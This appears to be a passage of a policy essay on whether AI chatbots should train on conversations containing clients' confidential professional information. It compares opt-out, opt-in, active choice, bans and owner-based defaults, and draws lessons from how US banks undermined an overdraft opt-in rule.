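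In two cases against Harcros Chemicals, another court went further. According to Baker Donelson, it barred the parties from putting even non-confidential case documents into open AI tools, but allowed closed, secure ones. One reason was that lawyers sometimes hand over a privileged document by mistake and need to get it back, which is practically impossible once a provider has trained a model on it.

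Both courts put the burden on the person who received the information, because she chooses the tool. EU law reaches a similar result for personal data. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a firm that has another company process such data on its behalf needs a contract with that company, which may act only on the firm's instructions. A provider that uses the data to improve its own model goes beyond those instructions.

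The gap has narrowed, but only for people who know their options. A sole practitioner can use an API that has training off by default, although it is built for software developers. In medicine, there are also products for individual clinicians. On an ordinary personal account, she can turn training off or use a temporary chat, which deals with the largest part of the training risk. Her client has the most to lose if she doesn't know about these options, but can't change the setting for her.

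## Which default rules would fit sensitive professional information

When an accountant enters a client's information into a chatbot, the client cannot change the accountant's training setting. The chatbot company could change the default, though, and a regulator might be able to require it to. The company could keep opt-out and explain it better, make every user choose, or switch to opt-in. It could also exclude professional information from training regardless of the setting, or base the default on who owns the information instead of which account it was entered through.

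### Three tests for a default

A default should give most people what they would choose if they understood the question. For ordinary chats, nobody outside the companies knows what they would choose, and people's own answers can conflict. Lauren Willis's *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014) cites a survey in which 84 percent of consumers said they would rather see targeted ads than pay for online content, but 93 percent of those consumers said they would refuse tracking if they had the choice.

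The answer is clearer for professional information, because clients, patients and employers also have an interest in it. Nobody appears to have surveyed them about training, but OpenAI offers free tokens to API customers who share their data, which suggests that well-informed customers would not generally share it otherwise. When an accountant pastes a client's accounts into a chatbot, the client gains almost nothing from a slightly better model but bears most of the risk if the details become public. Some clients would not care, but most would presumably refuse to let their information be used for training.

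A default also determines which party has to disclose information. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes pick a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to change the default. They called this a penalty default. In American sales law, for example, a merchant's goods come with a warranty that they are fit for ordinary use, and a seller who doesn't want to give the warranty has to say so, which warns the buyer.

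An AI company knows far more than its users about how it stores chats, who reads them and how often its filters fail. An accountant has to find this out for herself under an opt-out rule, whereas an opt-in rule means the company has to give her a reason to agree before it trains on her chats.

The last test is how much damage the default does when it is wrong for someone, and whether anyone can repair it. Opt-out wrongly includes default-followers who would have refused, and opt-in wrongly leaves out those who would have agreed. Let p be the share of default-followers who would refuse, L the loss from wrongly including one of them, and G the gain that a company and its users miss by wrongly leaving one out. Opt-out does less damage only when:

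L / G < (1 − p) / p

If 40 percent of people who keep the default would refuse (an invented figure), opt-out is the better rule as long as L is less than 1.5 times G. If 90 percent would refuse, which may be closer to the truth for clients' information, opt-out is better only if L is less than a ninth of G.

For most chats L is probably small, because the risk of a leak appears low. Professional information raises L, since the client's loss counts as well as the user's. Leaving out a willing user is also the easier error to correct, because the company can ask her next month, whereas no company will retrain a model to remove one client's accounts.

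### How the five rules compare

The table applies these tests to a conversation that contains a client's information.

| Rule | Does it match what informed clients would choose? | Who has to explain? | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out with clearer notice | Rarely | The company, in a notice it gains little from writing well | Training on information the client wanted kept out |
| Active choice | Only if the user refuses | The company, on one screen | The same error, less often |
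| Opt-in | Usually | The company, if it wants the data | Leaving out harmless chats from willing users |
| Ban on professional information | Yes | Nobody, since the user cannot waive it | Missing some professional chats and discarding some harmless ones |
| Default that follows the owner | Yes, if the company knows who the owner is | The company, to the owner | Treating pasted text as the user's own |

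Clearer notice is the easiest improvement, but it can only help so much. Willis cites researchers who simplified the language and layout of privacy policies and found that readers understood them barely any better. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, describe the cost of opting out as the key element in the design of default rules. The clicks would take the accountant almost no time, but she would spend much longer working out what the switch covers, which exceptions remain and whether her profession's rules allow her to leave it on. However good the notice is, it goes to her and not to her client.

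Active choice produces better evidence of what users want, provided the screen is neutral. Willis is sceptical of it for online tracking, arguing that it works badly when people are unsure of their options and preferences, and that most would click "yes" by reflex to get on with what they were doing. This objection is weaker for chatbots because a chatbot company could ask once, whereas every website and shop might ask about tracking.

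The company could also ask users whether they use the account for work that they have to keep confidential. Nearly all of them could answer, though some would do so carelessly. Many people cannot say whether they want a model to train on their chats, because they don't know what that involves. If an accountant said she used the account for confidential work, the company could turn training off and tell her why.

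Opt-in does well on all three tests for professional information, but a switch in a settings menu would probably collect very few conversations, even from people who would happily have agreed, if the empty cookie boxes on the German shopping site are a guide. The fairest version therefore asks people openly and leaves training off if they ignore the question. Even then, a lawyer who opts in because she likes the product would be contributing her clients' papers along with her own questions. A ban would prevent this because it applies even when the user has said yes.

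A default based on who owns the information would be the most accurate rule where the information carries a record of its owner. GitHub's exclusion of repositories that an enterprise owns already works like this. A chatbot company could do the same for files from an employer's shared drive, or for documents that a firm has electronically labelled as confidential. The record is lost when someone copies and pastes. The company could not tell from the text of the draft accounts in the accountant's chat that they belong to a client.

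Labels also work only if the company receiving them acts on them. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would by default ask websites not to track people, companies that track web users soon said they would ignore the request. An accounting firm that labelled all its files would likewise depend on AI companies to respect the labels.

### What a filter would miss

To enforce a ban, a company has to recognise professional information before training. Suppose it has one million chats from personal accounts with training on, and 50,000 of them contain professional information. (The numbers in this example are invented, since no company has published real ones.) If a filter catches 90 percent of the 50,000, the company removes 45,000 and trains on the other 5,000.

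The filter would also wrongly flag some ordinary chats. If it flagged 5 percent of the 950,000, the company would lose 47,500 of them, slightly more than the number of professional chats the filter caught. A stricter filter would catch more professional chats but also discard more ordinary ones, so the company has a reason to keep the filter loose.

Chats like the accountant's would be overrepresented among the 5,000, because software can easily spot a patient number or the words "privileged and confidential" but would have much more trouble with a question that could have come from a textbook. These chats are also harder for a stranger to use, which reduces the harm, although the client's competitors might still recognise the deal.

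An opt-in default changes how many chats reach the filter:

| Default | Professional chats before the filter | Professional chats used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Opt-in, with 20 percent of chats included | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Opt-in, with 20 percent of ordinary chats but only 5 percent of professional ones | 2,500 | 250 |

Under opt-out, the filter would have to catch 98 percent to get the number down to 1,000. But opt-in without a filter would let through 10,000, twice as many as opt-out with one. A company that wanted to protect clients would need both opt-in and a filter. About 800,000 chats, most of them harmless, would then be unavailable for training.

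A regulator would struggle to check compliance by reading chats, because that would expose the information the ban protects. It could instead run invented client files and patient notes through the filter and count how many it missed. This test would be useful, but it would only measure the filter's performance on the kinds of documents the regulator thought of.

A ban on training on sensitive professional information would be hard to define. Information is professional because its holder owes someone a duty, and that duty often isn't visible in the text. A lawyer's notes on a divorce and a novelist's notes for a divorce scene can look identical. If every failure to filter out professional information were unlawful, no company could safely train on chats. A workable ban would have to set a standard of effort, such as a maximum miss rate that an outside auditor tests.

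### How US banks got round a protective default

An opt-in rule protects people only if they do not end up opted in by other means. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) examines a US rule on overdrafts, which regulators modelled on the success of automatic pension enrolment. In an overdraft, a customer spends more than her account holds and the bank covers the difference for a fee. In 2006 the typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27, equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000 percent if the customer repaid the overdraft in a week. About 14 percent of customers paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees.

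From 2010, banks could charge overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had signed up for coverage. Regulators expected banks to resist, so they required customers to actively agree after receiving a separate notice of the fees, and required banks to offer the same account terms to people who declined.

Many of the customers the rule was meant to protect signed up for overdraft coverage anyway. In a sample of large banks, 15 percent of all accounts had coverage by the end of 2010, compared with 45 percent among people who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of the year. At the banks with the most sign-ups, that second figure was 66 percent. By 2012 some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers, and community banks that offered coverage reported that 60 percent of all accounts had it. Banks' total overdraft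 revenue fell by less than 15 percent, according to one estimate, though that figure includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover.

The banks used the methods that make defaults stick to move customers off the default. They described coverage as something customers already had, with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Some made customers accept or decline coverage before they could use online banking. Others sent staff to cash machines or phoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some let people who signed up cover a shortfall by the end of the day, a benefit that Willis considers a plain breach of the equal-terms requirement. Marketing firms also advised banks to offer gifts or cash for a reply.

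In surveys by consumer groups, almost half of those who had signed up for overdraft coverage said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. About 60 percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments that did not exist. These groups had campaigned for tighter rules, so they had an interest in such findings, but a 2012 Pew survey had similar results. More than half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year did not believe they had ever agreed to coverage.

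Banks' experience with overdrafts weakens the case for penalty defaults. Ayres and Gertner's theory predicts that a bank will explain overdrafts to win customers over, but banks found that confusing customers also worked.

Even so, the default had some effect. Before the rule, most banks covered these payments for a fee without asking customers. After two years of intensive selling, many customers still had no coverage, and more than half of the heaviest overdrafters in the large-bank sample had not signed up by the end of 2010. Willis acknowledges that her analysis cannot show whether the people who signed up were worse off. The overdraft case is good evidence that a determined company can weaken a protective default, but weaker evidence that it can eliminate the default's effect.

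### Prompts, bundles and rewards in a chatbot

Willis identifies four conditions under which protective defaults fail: a company strongly opposes the default, the company can reach people when they are able to change the default, the decision is confusing, and people have no settled preference. The last three plainly hold for chatbots, since users open the app often, misunderstand what the training switch does, and give conflicting answers about privacy.

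It is less certain how strongly the companies would oppose an opt-in default, because they have never shown how much the current default is worth to them. A frequent overdrafter could bring a bank hundreds of dollars a year, whereas one person's chats are worth little to an AI company, so the company is unlikely to phone users at home to ask for consent. But it can show them a pop-up repeatedly at almost no cost.

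Repetition matters because a user has to say yes only once. Suppose each prompt wins over one in ten of the people still refusing, whether it persuades them or wears them down. After ten prompts, the share who have agreed is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

At each request, nine in ten people refused, yet about two-thirds eventually opted in. In the filter example, that would let through 3,250 professional chats instead of 1,000. An opt-in rule therefore has to limit how often the company may ask again, and should treat a refusal as lasting at least until the company changes how it uses the data.

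Bundling is a subtler form of pressure. A company could reserve longer chat history, better memory or its newest model for people who allow training, and some ChatGPT users have already complained of losing features this way. A sole practitioner who wants to look up last month's questions about a client would feel that pressure more than someone who asks for recipes. The overdraft rule banned such bundles, but banks still found a way to offer perks. A similar rule for chatbots would therefore need somebody to compare the features available to users who allow training with those available to users who refuse.

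Rewards for sharing data, such as OpenAI's free tokens, are worse when the information belongs to someone else, because the professional gets the discount while the client bears the risk. Rewarding novelists for sharing their own drafts is much easier to defend.

Since 2010, US credit card companies have also needed customers' consent before charging a fee for going over the credit limit. Most did not campaign for that consent, because the law had capped the fees at about $35 a month and the companies decided that the remaining revenue was not worth the effort. A ban on training with professional information could similarly leave AI companies with little reason to press lawyers for consent.

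### The case for opt-out

The best argument for opt-out is that people who volunteer their conversations for training differ from other users. They are probably more enthusiastic about the product and more comfortable with technology. A model trained only on their conversations might serve other people worse, particularly speakers of languages that few volunteers use. Microsoft makes a similar argument for training on Copilot chats.

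This is a serious point about ordinary chats, but a company could address it without an opt-out default by paying people from the groups it lacks to contribute. King and colleagues add that Microsoft and OpenAI present training as good for everyone without setting out the risks to users. The need for data from these groups is also a weak argument for including professional information. In the filter example, a perfect filter would remove 5 percent of chats, and the model's ability in regional languages is unlikely to depend on them.

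Safety is a stronger reason for an opt-out default. A fraudster who wants help with a scam will not volunteer his chats, so a scam filter trained only on volunteers' chats would miss the people it is meant to catch. But a company can keep this use separate. Anthropic already trains its safety systems on flagged chats whatever the user's setting, so it does not need a general opt-out default for that purpose. This separation would not fully protect professionals, because a forensic accountant's chats may be flagged too, but it would limit the use of their information to the safety systems.

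Supporters of opt-out can also appeal to fairness. Everyone who uses a chatbot benefits from earlier users' conversations, so people who refuse training enjoy improvements without contributing to them. OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", reflects this idea, and King and colleagues describe the wording as an attempt to make users feel guilty. That seems harsh, since many people like to help and there is nothing wrong with a company asking. But the companies don't apply the fairness argument to their business customers, who get the improvements with training off by default. The client of a sole practitioner may also not use the chatbot at all, in which case he owes nothing in return.

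*Opt-In Mandates Shouldn't Be Included in Privacy Laws*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, treats people's lack of knowledge as a main argument for opt-in laws. It quotes Eric Null, a lawyer who supports opt-in: "Opt-out assumes they know, when in reality we all know they don't." The British survey of chatbot users supports his claim. If nearly everyone knew about the setting, opt-out would be much easier to justify for ordinary chats, but it would remain a poor rule for professional information because the client still wouldn't have been asked.

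### What researchers recommend

King and colleagues want US policymakers to require opt-in for training, and they say companies should never opt children in by default. They also recommend a comprehensive federal privacy law, clearer documents about AI training, more investment in privacy-protecting technology, and automatic removal of personal information from chats and uploaded files. They consider automatic removal the minimum, however long a company keeps the data, and would like users to have simple tools for removing personal details themselves.

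The opt-in recommendation rests mainly on the principle that people should agree before a company uses their data. The study examined policies, so it could not show what users would choose or how much a model would lose under an opt-in rule. Jennifer King, the lead author, says in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) that society must decide whether the possible gains in capability are worth the loss of privacy. The proposed filter would help patients more than the accountant's client, because it targets personal details such as health data and social security numbers, and a company's draft accounts may contain neither.

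A chatbot doesn't have to be trained on its users' conversations. Apple says it does not train its AI on user data, and the Swiss company Proton says it keeps no logs of chats with its assistant. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, which keeps a client's file in the office. That option suits a sole practitioner with some technical skill, though the models that fit on an ordinary computer are weaker than the best commercial ones.

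End-to-end encryption promises that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training a shared AI model on encrypted messages is incompatible with that promise, even if the model never repeats a message word for word. The paper argues that a model's answers depend on everything it trained on, so anyone who uses the model gets something derived from other people's messages.

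That standard is too strict for most professional work, which relies on outside services that can read clients' files. A related recommendation from Knodel and colleagues fits that work much better. They say that if software has to process encrypted messages away from the user's device, it should use them only to fulfil that user's requests. This is close to the standards that the accounting profession and the GDPR already set for a firm's outside suppliers.

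They also recommend that AI features in encrypted apps be off by default, and that companies ask for consent to each feature separately instead of treating consent to messaging as consent to AI. Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it. Companies should warn people that opting out cannot remove data from models already trained on it, and should ask them to renew their consent from time to time. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would not have met these conditions.

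Asking people to renew their consent sounds like the repeated prompting that wore down bank customers. But it protects people who have already agreed, provided the company turns training off when they don't answer. Repeatedly asking people who refused wears them down.

Knodel and colleagues note that people cannot consent for someone else unless the law lets them represent that person. They mention group conversations and genetic data, which reveals facts about a whole family. The accountant's chat is similar, which is the main reason to prefer a rule that doesn't depend on whether she consents.

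### What companies could do now and what needs a regulator

An AI company could adopt most of these measures without waiting for a new law. It could ask at sign-up whether the user handles confidential work, and keep training off if they do. It could offer individual professionals the same default it gives business customers. OpenAI's product for individual clinicians shows that a separate plan for one profession is possible. When a user rates a reply, the company could collect only that reply, or ask before collecting the whole conversation. It could also respect confidentiality labels on files, stop asking people who have refused training to allow it, and publish its filter's miss rate on test documents.

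A company that made these changes alone would lose some data that its rivals kept. A voluntary default is also easy to reverse, as Anthropic's switch to opt-out showed. Knodel and colleagues point out that Apple's AI features for the iPhone were off by default at first and on by default by iOS 18.3, two updates later. A regulator could hold all the companies to the same rule and stop them from quietly reversing it.

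A regulator would also have to audit filters, check that people who refuse get the same features, and limit repeated consent prompts, because a company cannot credibly do these things for itself. European regulators could begin with existing law by asking any company that relies on legitimate interests why it needs chats that contain clients' information. That law covers only personal data, so a client company's trade secrets would still need protection from contracts or another law.

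American regulators have less power, since the FTC mostly enforces promises that companies have chosen to make. Willis warns that the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech, also limits the government's control over how companies present a choice. She adds that rules strong enough to make a protective default last often restrict choice, which policymakers wanted to avoid by using a default. That objection matters for ordinary chats, because some users want to contribute them, but it matters much less for professional information, because users aren't entitled to decide whether to contribute it.

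Some scholars would rather regulate how companies behave after they have the data. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that consumer chatbots feel private but operate under "nothing resembling professional secrecy". Knodel and colleagues describe proposals to change that, including the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that holders of sensitive information should owe duties like those of a trustee. Solove proposes that companies owe a duty of loyalty and a duty not to create unreasonable risks. Such duties would protect the client wherever his information ended up, even if his accountant had never opened the settings page, but defining them would take years of legislation and court cases.

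Professional bodies and employers can act sooner. Willis lists placing an intermediary between the company and the consumer as one way to strengthen a protective default, and WSU's approval rule for personal Copilot plans gives the employer that role. An accounting institute could publish a list of chatbot plans that meet its confidentiality rules, so members would only have to check the list. The institute could not force AI companies to change their defaults, but companies that wanted the profession's business would have a reason to do so.
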